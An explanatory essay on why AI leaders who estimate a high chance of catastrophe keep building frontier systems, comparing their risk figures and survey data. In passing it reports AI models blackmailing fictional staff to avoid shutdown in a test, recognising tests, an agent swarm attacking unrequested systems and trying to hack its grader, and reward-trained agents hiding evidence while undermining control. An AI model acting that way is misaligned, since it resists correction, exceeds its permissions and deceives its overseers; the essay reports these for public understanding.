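# Why AI leaders who expect a high risk of catastrophe keep building frontier systems

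## Why does it seem odd to fear a technology and build it?

Several heads of leading artificial intelligence (AI) companies say the technology might kill everyone, yet they compete to make it more powerful. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told an audience in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", according to Truthdig's *The Madness of the Race to Build Artificial General Intelligence*. In May of that year, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed an open letter on the risk of human extinction from AI, and their companies have kept building it since.

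The puzzle drew wide public attention in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Within days, Amodei published an essay asking the whole industry to slow down, and Altman told *Fortune* that AI could escape human control. In *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, Umoh asked what it means to give such a warning while competing to make the technology stronger.

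Neither man proposed to stop. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic celebrated its Nasdaq listing, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and he asked Congress to impose the same kind of slowdown on its rivals (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l’IA*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that stopping or pausing altogether would be "both infeasible and undesirable".

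### What the companies make and what their leaders fear

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and a frontier AI company builds them and sells access to them. Its engineers train a very large network of adjustable numbers on an enormous body of human writing, rather than writing out the system's behaviour rule by rule. The network picks up general knowledge and a wide range of humanlike habits from this writing, and further training steers how it answers and acts. More computing power and training improve the system fairly predictably at almost every mental skill that researchers can measure, so a company that wants a stronger product uses more of both. The systems now write much of the code for their successors.

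The fear of losing control comes from this method. Training is closer to "growing" something than to "building" it, as Amodei explained in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Developers can see how a model behaves in the situations they try, but they only partly understand what goes on inside it and cannot be sure how it will behave elsewhere. In one staged experiment at Anthropic, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could shut it down. Other companies' leading models often did the same. One version of Claude also recognised that it was being tested in some of its safety tests, which makes those tests much less informative. The worry is that a system far more capable than people, working many times faster, will have a fault of this kind that nobody finds until it is too late to intervene.

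By September, Amodei could cite an incident from outside the laboratory. In a case involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe, and that every company should act as if the failure had been its own.

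People can misuse an AI system that follows instructions perfectly. Amodei's main example is biological weapons. Most people who could make and release a plague are highly trained and have careers to lose, and very few of them want to. Most people who do want to kill on that scale lack the skill. A system that could walk anybody through the work step by step would remove this protection.

### Probabilities and expected value

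People who work on AI often express these fears as a number, informally called p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Catastrophe here means human extinction or a comparably severe and permanent loss, such as humanity losing control of its future. Axios noted in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that speakers do not always mean the same thing by "doom". The number is a degree of belief, like the odds a person would accept on a bet, because nobody can rerun history to count how often advanced AI ends badly. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning pioneer of the field who has given his own figure, calls all such numbers a "gut feeling".

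Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of the AI company xAI, have put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 percent. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares such risks with those accepted in bridge design. Structural engineers generally design a bridge so that its chance of serious failure over fifty years is below one in 100,000. A one-in-ten risk is ten thousand times that limit, and a bridge failure does not threaten the whole human species.

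Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what you stand to gain. The standard way to weigh the two is to calculate expected value, by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the example of a taxi ride with your two closest relatives. A canal bridge ahead begins to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. If each of the four people has forty years left to live, a 1% chance of losing those 160 years is an expected loss of about nineteen months. The jump would save the four of them only twenty minutes in total, so you say no.

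Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, then applies the same multiplication to humanity. If releasing one new AI model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the average toll would be 8,000 deaths. He does not rest his case on that sum, because decision theorists have long disputed whether a tiny chance of a vast loss should govern what we do. That dispute matters much less at the probabilities the leaders themselves name, because one in ten is not a tiny chance. It implies an average toll of 800 million deaths.

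### Why the conduct is not yet a contradiction

The taxi story leaves out any reason to jump. If a burning fuel tanker were on the road behind the car, a careful passenger might tell the driver to jump, while still believing that the jump has a 1% chance of killing everyone. The same is true if one passenger will die without reaching a hospital in the next few minutes. And if the driver said "1%" only to sound daring, there was no real estimate to weigh. An expected-value calculation is a comparison of options, so the danger of one option alone does not settle what to do.

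The statements "This technology might kill everyone" and "I am building it" don't contradict each other. To show that a leader is being inconsistent, a critic must also show that the leader means the warning, believes stopping would reduce the danger by an amount that matters, and thinks nothing he hopes to gain from AI, for the world or for himself, is worth the extra danger. If all three are true, he is acting against his own judgement. If any is false, his conduct makes sense given his own views, though it may still be wrong.

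Amodei rejects the premise about stopping because he thinks Anthropic's existence makes the overall risk smaller. He also objects to how the question is usually put. In his November essay, he describes people who imagine AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and replies that the risk depends on how people build the technology. If so, someone who fears AI could have a reason to help build it. This makes his position coherent, but it does not show that Anthropic has made the world safer.

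Explanations of the leaders' conduct come down to four:

- Building lowers the risk, because others would build the technology anyway and would take less care.
- The gamble is worth taking, because the good that AI may do outweighs the chance of catastrophe.
- Interests have bent the belief: the leader reached a conclusion because it suited his fortune or ambitions, and then found reasons for it that he believes.
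- The leaders do not mean the warnings, which serve to advertise a powerful product or to invite regulation that suits the companies.

Rationalization differs from the other explanations on this list because it concerns how a leader came to hold his reasons rather than what they are. A leader can sincerely say that rivals would be more reckless, but may have come to believe it because it lets him justify running a very valuable company, so his sincerity does not rule out rationalization. *Making Sense of the Death Race* makes this kind of argument: people at AI companies now say that China will build the technology if they do not, but they did not give that reason when OpenAI began. The essay presents this as a guess about motive, and the inference is not a strong one, because a reason adopted late can still be good and can even be the one that now motivates people.

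The same essay also suggests that some executives are somewhere between conviction and pretence, accepting the arguments for danger in the abstract without ever feeling that their friends and children might die of it. That would explain how they can talk calmly about extinction and go back to work. This explanation is hard to test, since someone who was frightened and hiding it would also seem calm in public.

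Several of these explanations can be true of one person. In a single sentence of the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for continuing: authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are great, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed this last point. Musk, explaining in June 2025 why he had joined the race after years of warnings, said that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. He thought the result would most likely be good, but said that even if it was not, he would like to be alive to see it. His reasoning partly resembles the argument from rivals, but it lacks Amodei's claim that taking part makes things safer. His other reasons are hope for benefits and curiosity, and satisfying that curiosity would reward him personally while exposing the public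 to the risk.

Altman has lately put more weight on the benefits. In October 2026 he said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of what AI offers (Tangermann, 2026, *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*). "Bad things" is much milder than extinction, so the remark does not show that he would gamble with human survival. A judgment about one of these men cannot be assumed to apply to the others.

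### Belief, motive and justification

Arguments about these leaders tend to mix up three questions: whether they believe their own warnings, why they keep building, and whether they are right to do so. People often mistake an answer to one for an answer to all three.

People inside the companies have said fairly directly that they believe the danger is real. Coxon wrote that the fear was earnest and "not a marketing stunt". *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) reports that two senior Anthropic researchers publicly backed that account, along with critics' charge that the companies are hyping their products. Both could be right, since a warning can promote a technology whether or not the speaker means it. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, observes that extinction warnings can double as a pitch for the technology's extraordinary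 power.

The speaker's belief also doesn't settle how dangerous AI is. Another page of the companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, responds to the suspicion of hype by arguing that nobody can learn whether AI will kill us by debating the schemes of executives. A warning may be right or wrong whether or not the person giving it is sincere. The Truthdig article, whose writer doubts that AI will kill everyone, gives the example of a neighbour, Tom, who says that his chemistry experiments could kill everybody in the building. You may suspect Tom of lying and still have good reason to call the police.

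A leader's motives do not determine whether the work is justified, because someone who cares only about money might happen to make the world safer, and someone with excellent motives might make it more dangerous. Häggström rejects the idea that the leaders are unaware of the risk. He names several forces that keep them going, including the belief that someone else would do it anyway, market incentives, and confidence that "we can handle it" by solving the safety problem in time. He believes that all of these contribute, but still concludes that the conduct is morally impermissible, since explaining an act does not excuse it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that Amodei should not decide how fast the industry moves.

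Whether the risk is justified also depends on consent, which an expected-value calculation leaves out. The taxi driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman, Häggström points out, has asked few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives are at stake. Häggström acknowledges that no large project could ever go ahead if every person had a veto, so he asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. When he wrote in August 2025, he could not point to any such election.

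## What have the leaders said about the risk?

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published it on 30 May. Gendron (2023), in *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war*, reported the same day that the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. Few people from the largest technology companies did. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, which surveys executives' statements up to December 2024, reports that the signers included Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and Bill Gates, who had held no formal role at Microsoft since 2020.

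The signers did not say how likely extinction is. Someone who put the odds at one in a thousand could have agreed with the statement, as could someone who put them at one in two. Individually, Amodei and Musk have given percentages, while Altman and Hassabis have declined to. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis, once gave a range too wide to be very informative.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei gave his best-known estimate on 17 September 2025, when an interviewer at a summit in Washington asked for his p(doom). He said he hated the term, but put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and that they go "really, really well" at 75%, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025).

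The interviewer's term, as Axios explained it, means the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei's answer was broader. A plague that killed a billion people would presumably count as things going "really, really badly", and so would a lasting dictatorship run with AI, though most of humanity would survive either one. Listing him as giving a 25% chance of extinction is therefore a mistake. His two numbers also add up to 100, which leaves no room for a mixed future, so he was probably dividing the possibilities very roughly.

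Amodei's estimate has hardly changed. He had already given 25% before that summit. In an interview summarised in June 2026 by the Chinese business site Huxiu, he put the chance that AI causes the collapse of civilisation at 10 to 25%, and said Anthropic's precautions could lower the risk but not remove it. Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026) gives his words in translation, so "collapse of civilisation" may not be his own phrase. In September 2026, Shontell (2026) reported the same range in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Anthropic's business grew enormously over this period.

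Amodei's emphasis has shifted more than his estimate of the risk. In July 2023 he warned a business audience that AI could become too independent for people to control (Oreskovic, 2023, *A.I. could become too independent for us to control*). In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay on how well things might go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". By June 2025 he was complaining to reporters that everybody assumes the optimists and the doomers are exaggerating and nobody asks "what if they're right?" (Axios, 2025, *Behind the Curtain*). His January 2026 essay is mostly about dangers, but in it he calls the idea that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief".

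Amodei used his sharpest language in September 2026. On September 12 he warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies put more time into safeguards, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). The next day he said on television that "For too long the industry lied" about the risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He gave no new percentage on either occasion.

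### Elon Musk

At an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024, Musk put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%. He was raising billions of dollars for xAI at the time, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) pointed out in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. At an event for Tesla fans in 2025, he gave the same range in terms of the good outcome. He said the future was "80%, maybe 90% likely to be awesome", with perhaps a 10% chance of a situation "like Terminator", according to the transcript on Gigafact's *Elon Musk* page.

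Coverage of that figure in 2026 shows how lists of p(doom) estimates go wrong. On 23 July *The Economist* released an interview in which its editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, reminded Musk that he had once given a 10 to 20% chance of killer robots wiping out humanity, and asked whether he had changed his view. He replied that the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side. When she asked again whether he still believed in 10 to 20%, he talked about the heat death of the universe. In the transcript of this exchange, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), only Minton Beddoes mentions the number. Yet the summary printed above the transcript describes Musk as maintaining the estimate, and Fong, in *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI*, presented it as his latest assessment. Musk did not reject the number, and he may have repeated it elsewhere in the conversation,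 which ran to ninety minutes according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, but the safest entry for July 2026 is "not zero".

In the same interview, Musk said it was unlikely that humans would still be in charge in ten years, and compared our position beside such machines to that of chimpanzees beside us. He doesn't consider this a catastrophe. He expects an "age of amazing abundance", and said that even if there were a stop button "we probably shouldn't press it". If humanity losing control of its future does count as a catastrophe, then Musk thinks catastrophe is likely, and his 10 to 20% covers only the robots killing everyone. Minton Beddoes asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up. According to the transcript, he answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it."

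### Sam Altman

Altman's early statements were the most alarming of any leader discussed here. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June, while helping to set up OpenAI, he said that AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", but that in the meantime there would be great companies (quoted in Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). The June remark was plainly a quip and should not be counted as an estimate, though taken literally it would put the chance above one half, higher than any percentage Amodei or Musk has given.

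Sam Altman was still speaking of "lights out for all of us" in early 2023. That November he told an interviewer "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and predicted "the best world ever". An essay he published in September 2024 does not mention extinction, and the only specific downside it mentions is disruption to jobs. Obsolete compares these remarks and concludes that he played down the danger as OpenAI came closer to profit and he came closer to power.

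On 30 July 2026, a reporter on Capitol Hill asked Sam Altman for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. Altman called the odds "very low" but refused to give a number or even a range. He said anyone willing to name an exact figure must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026).

Six weeks later Altman sounded much more worried. He told Axios that the models were becoming superhuman in many respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He told Shontell that no gamble with humanity is acceptable and that he would stand up to his investors if he had to pause or stop. On 23 September, he and Amodei both urged world leaders to cooperate, warning that the technology could outpace humanity's ability to control it (Compton and Lachter, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs warn AI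 could threaten humanity without safeguards*). "Very low" and "unknown waters" can both honestly describe one belief, since a person can think a disaster improbable and still not trust his own estimate. Altman has not tried to combine the two into a single number, which would be hard to do.

### Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg

Hassabis has been steadier in tone and gives no figure for the risk in the statements gathered here. In November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, he told *TIME* that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", and he likened some people in his field to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025) recalled the conversation in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*.

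Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis spoke of "catastrophic outcomes" at a conference in San Francisco on 4 December 2025. He meant attacks on energy and water systems by people using AI, a far milder outcome than extinction. He thought such attacks were "probably almost already happening now". On p(doom), he would only say that the number is above zero, according to the summary in TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*. His colleague Lila Ibrahim, who also signed the 2023 statement, likewise said "not zero" in August 2026 and disagreed with Musk's predictions, Royle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*. Hassabis has gone further on remedies, calling on the United States in July 2026 to set up a watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate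 an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

Legg answered the question long before anyone else on this list. In 2011, a year after he founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, an interviewer asked him how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction. Legg put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Because the interviewer asked only about badly made AI, his answer is not a forecast for AI in general. He did call AI his "number 1 risk for this century", ahead of an engineered pathogen.

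In 2023 he told TIME that there was a 70% chance that he and others would have solved, by 2028, the problem of making powerful AI behave as its makers intend. "I have a feeling this is doable," he said. He still gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by the same year. The remaining 30% is not his p(doom), because an unsolved problem need not end in disaster, and the problem might be solved after 2028 but before human-level AI arrives.

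### The estimates beside the growth of the companies

| Person | Role | Estimate | Outcome named | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | September 2025 | Axios |
| Dario Amodei | | 10–25% | Collapse of civilisation (translated) | June 2026 | Huxiu |
| Elon Musk | Founder, xAI | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | October 2024 | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
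| Elon Musk | | "Not zero" | Harm from AI and robots | July 2026 | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | "Very low"; refused a number | AI wipes out humanity | July 2026 | TMZ |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Above zero; refused a number | "Doom", undefined | December 2025 | TeamDay |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder, DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction within a year of human-level AI, if badly made | 2011 | Interview with a blogger |

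Most of these men feared AI before they ran AI companies. Altman published his blog post nearly a year before OpenAI was formally founded. Amodei had discussed the risk in 2013, eight years before he founded Anthropic with his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI colleagues. He said he quit OpenAI to build a model people could trust more, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023). At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said the decision came from a worry that the models are unpredictable, and that if they were going to matter so much, "we really needed to get it right".

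According to Fortune (2026), Google's purchase of DeepMind in January 2014 scared Musk so much that he decided to launch a rival with Altman. He told *The Economist* that he had meant OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, but that OpenAI and then Anthropic had sped up AI, "which wasn't really my intention". He still founded xAI in 2023. He said that when AI is accelerating on every side, you can be sad about it or "join the club".

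Obsolete argued in 2024 that AI leaders had become calmer as their companies succeeded, at least in public. Altman had stopped talking about extinction and Amodei had turned to the benefits. The article attributed this mainly to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but allowed that they might have changed their minds. The record since then fits that account less well. Amodei's range has not changed, and his warnings were loudest in September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios. Altman grew more alarmed that same month, when OpenAI was larger than ever, and told Shontell that a stock-market listing would be "ill-timed" because of the safety concerns. Musk's figure held from 2024 to 2025, and by 2026 he had become more relaxed about it without withdrawing it. The statements by Hassabis and Legg can't be compared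 over time, because Hassabis never gave an estimate that could rise or fall and Legg's two answers were to different questions.

### Leaders who build without the alarm

Several people with as much at stake in AI have never expressed anything like this fear, and a good explanation of the worried leaders has to account for them too. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, trains large models, was asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. "More hysterical," he said. In April 2024 he was more careful, saying only that nothing Meta or others would work on in the next year came close to an existential risk. According to ABC7 Los Angeles, Meta disclosed in August 2026 that one of its models had found ways around another company's digital security, much as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had in July.

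Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on. He told a *New Yorker* writer in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology, and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". But in the same profile he insisted that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. He and Amodei have argued in public, and in 2025 Amodei accused him of an "outrageous lie" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft told *WIRED* in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, though his chief technology officer had signed the extinction statement a few days or weeks earlier.

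The computer scientist Yann LeCun worked for years at Meta and has since founded AMI Labs. According to Axios, he has said that any guess at p(doom) is a wild one, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". He has given no percentage, and his comparison does not put the risk at zero.

Obsolete found that in 2024 Musk was the only sitting head of a very large technology company who talked about extinction. If such talk were simply good for sales, the richest companies would presumably use it too. Amodei and Musk are also wealthy and have not dismissed the danger, which suggests that wealth alone doesn't make people do so. Neither point is decisive, because a small company looking for investors and a giant trying to keep regulators away may profit from opposite stories. Zuckerberg, at least, had a commercial reason for wanting less talk of danger. According to Cade Metz's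 book *Genius Makers*, as Obsolete relates, he invited Musk to meet him and several Facebook researchers in 2014, hoping to persuade Musk to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world.

Apart from LeCun's, these remarks date from 2024 or earlier, when AI systems were much weaker. Some of the speakers may have changed their minds since. Google's leaders were already hard to classify. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive and Hassabis's boss, said in 2025 that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high" while also saying he was optimistic. He gave no number for the risk. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly thinks AI could kill everyone and isn't troubled by it. Several people whom Obsolete does not name say he has privately called efforts to prevent this "speciesist".

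## What do their probabilities mean?

In September 2026, Axios listed estimates of AI risk from Hinton (10 to 20%), Musk (20%) and Amodei (25%) one after another. The three men were answering different questions, so their numbers don't show that Amodei is the most worried.

Two people who both say "20%" can mean very different things. One may be counting only extinction, and the other a broader range of bad outcomes. They may have different time periods in mind, or one may be assuming that nobody slows down. One may have moved his figure towards what other experts think, while the other reports only his own judgement.

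### Outcome and time span

A consistent person must give a broader outcome a higher probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, and thinks half of all bad futures would leave survivors, must put the chance of things going badly at 40%. Amodei's 25% was for the broader outcome, and Hinton's 10 to 20% was for extinction. If fewer than two in five of the bad futures Amodei has in mind end in extinction, his figure for extinction is below Hinton's range.

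The period a probability covers matters just as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, said in September that the chance of human extinction within the next decade is over 10%. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's controlling nonprofit, said the chance of an AI takeover within one year was closer to 10% than 1%. Hubinger's 10% comes to about 1% a year if spread evenly over the decade.

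Small yearly risks also add up. With a steady 4% risk each year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for ten years is 0.96^10, or about 66%. So a person who says "4% a year" and a person who says "a third over the next decade" agree. The best-known figures from Amodei and Musk have no time span, so nobody can convert them this way.

### Conditions and other people's opinions

A conditional estimate applies only if some condition is met, for example that companies carry on as they are, that somebody soon builds superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything), or that governments fail to coordinate. Alexander (2026) recalls in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Christiano once spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" shortly after human-level AI arrives. That figure doesn't indicate when human-level AI will arrive, so someone who expects it in a century could accept the 50%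 and still think that the risk to people alive today is tiny.

An unconditional estimate averages over all the ways things might go. People rarely say whether their estimate is conditional or unconditional, and listeners usually assume it is unconditional.

The last difference, which is harder to spot, is whether people have adjusted their estimates for other people's opinions. Suppose one researcher's own reasoning leads her to 50% and a colleague's leads him to 2%. They respect each other equally, so each moves halfway, and both now say 26%. An outsider hears two experts agree on a number that neither reached alone. Hinton has said that he adjusts for other people's opinions. Adjusting is sensible if you are deciding what to do and think the others know as much as you. But it also makes it a mistake to treat several similar figures as independent confirmation of one another, since some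 speakers may have adjusted toward the others.

### How to average over different futures

To get an unconditional estimate, you take each path the world might follow, multiply the risk on that path by the chance of the path, and add up the results. With two paths, one where the companies and governments coordinate and one where they don't, the formula is:

P(catastrophe) = P(coordination) × P(catastrophe if coordination) + P(no coordination) × P(catastrophe if no coordination)

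Suppose a leader thinks there is a 25% chance of coordination, and that the risk of catastrophe is 4% with it and 32% without it. The coordinated path adds 0.25 × 0.04, or 1 percentage point, to his overall estimate, and the uncoordinated path adds 0.75 × 0.32, or 24 points. The total is 25%, the same as Amodei's estimate, though the inputs here are invented.

A second leader might also put the risk at 25%, but think it is the same whether or not anyone coordinates, because the technical problem is equally hard either way. Raising the chance of coordination from 25% to 50% would cut the first leader's estimate of the total risk to 18%. It would not change the second leader's estimate, so he should put his effort into research instead. If a company head says only that the risk is 25%, you can't tell which view he holds, though his lobbying or spending may offer a clue.

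### Christiano's two statements

Christiano is a useful example because he has given unusually many figures and usually explains what they refer to. He led work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) at OpenAI until 2021, and later headed AI safety at a US government institute. He doesn't run a frontier company, but in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. The Foundation also gave him a non-voting seat on the company's board.

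In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if anyone builds it before alignment methods are more reliable than they are now. He gave two reasons for thinking the danger was close. First, AI systems may soon do all the work of AI research, and each improvement would then produce better researchers to make the next one. He thought the six months after that point could bring more progress in algorithms than nearly a decade before it. Second, developers train AI agents to collect as much reward as they can, which may teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

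The sentence about losing control is conditional, and Christiano attached no date to it. It is therefore consistent with the lower short-term risks he gave in the same statement, 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. For example, if his "I expect" means a 75% chance, and there is a 20% chance that somebody builds such a system within three years, the three-year risk is 0.75 × 0.20, or 15%. He called his 4% and 15% figures "all-things-considered", a phrase forecasters often use for an estimate that already allows for other people's views, though he did not say whose views he had included. He also wrote that they conveyed roughly how big he thought the problem was and did not come from a precise model.

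In November Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, and opened with an unconditional forecast that he called his most important sentence: there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". According to Wells (2026), who reported the lectures in *Driverless*, Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, and said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if nobody did. So his figures are for a catastrophe in the sense used here, and his figure for extinction alone would be lower.

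A person can accept the September sentence and reject the November one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is thirty years away might agree that we would lose control of it if we built it carelessly, and still see little risk before 2030. Agreeing with the November sentence also requires believing that somebody is fairly likely to build it soon.

| When | What he was estimating | Condition | Estimate |
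|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Loss of control within one year | None | 4% |
| September 2026 | Loss of control within three years | None | 15% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | None | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within one year | Developers go full speed ahead | "Significantly more than" 10% |
| November 2026 | Takeover within three years | Development goes as fast as possible | "Something like a coin flip" |
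| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year | Nobody slows down | About 1 in 3 |

Christiano's one-year figures for November come from his interview with Patel (2026), published as *Paul Christiano*. The first figure allows for a slowdown and the second doesn't, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain the jump from 15% to 50%. If the fast path already carried a 50% risk in September, it can have had at most a 30% chance then, even if every slower path were perfectly safe. The chance would have to be lower still given what Christiano told the Toronto audience, which was that the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if governments put the brakes on.

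So he must have become more worried in those two months, and the unconditional one-year figures also roughly doubled. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month.

Conditions also change as people retell them. Wells gives the condition on Christiano's estimate of about 50% as development continuing as rapidly as possible, while EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gives it as AI companies failing to take proactive steps. These conditions differ because a company could take many safety steps without slowing down. Wells's subtitle has a top researcher predicting that AI "will probably kill most of us", but Christiano told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely way for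 most people in the room to die. An AI accident could be the most likely single cause of death and still be less likely than all the other causes combined.

### What researchers say when someone asks all of them the same question

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because everyone in a group answers the same question. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In September 2026 it posted the results of its 2024 survey. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* calls that survey the largest of its kind "conducted at the time", although 2,778 people had answered the 2023 one. AI Impacts invites people who have published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Most are academics with no tie to a company, so Alexander cites the survey as evidence against the idea that the warnings are a sales pitch.

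More than half of the 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", which is nearly the same as catastrophe in the sense used here. The median answer was therefore at least 10%. By that standard, the low ends of Amodei's and Musk's ranges are ordinary opinions among AI researchers. Alexander guesses that the numbers would be higher now, since the researchers answered two years ago.

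People's answers vary with the wording of the question. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked it in four ways. One version asked about the long-run effect of advanced AI and offered "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as a possible outcome. The other three asked more directly about extinction or disempowerment: one in general terms, one limited to the next 100 years, and one about humans failing to control future AI systems. The median answer was 5% for three versions and 10% for the one about control.

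This result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered the different extinction questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves. But people commonly judge an event more likely when someone describes how it might happen, and here mentioning the cause doubled the median. The 100-year limit should have lowered the answers a little, but the median stayed the same. Many respondents were probably choosing between round numbers.

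The share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance also varied with the question's wording. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* reports 38% for the "extremely bad" version and between 41% and 51% for the others. Because one version had already passed half in 2023, "more than half" in 2024 is weak evidence that researchers had grown more worried, unless the two figures come from the same wording.

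AI Impacts makes a reasonable case that the differences are small. It argues in its methods *FAQ* that thousands of researchers, asked in several ways, gave a median of at least 5% each time. The median for the "extremely bad" question was also 5% in both 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, though another group of researchers got 2% with a similar question.

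Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main professional association for AI researchers, was one of about 20,000 people AI Impacts invited to take a survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions because he thought many took the viewpoint of people already worried about extinction (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Only about one in seven of those invited answered. If others who shared his view also declined, the results would overstate how worried researchers are.

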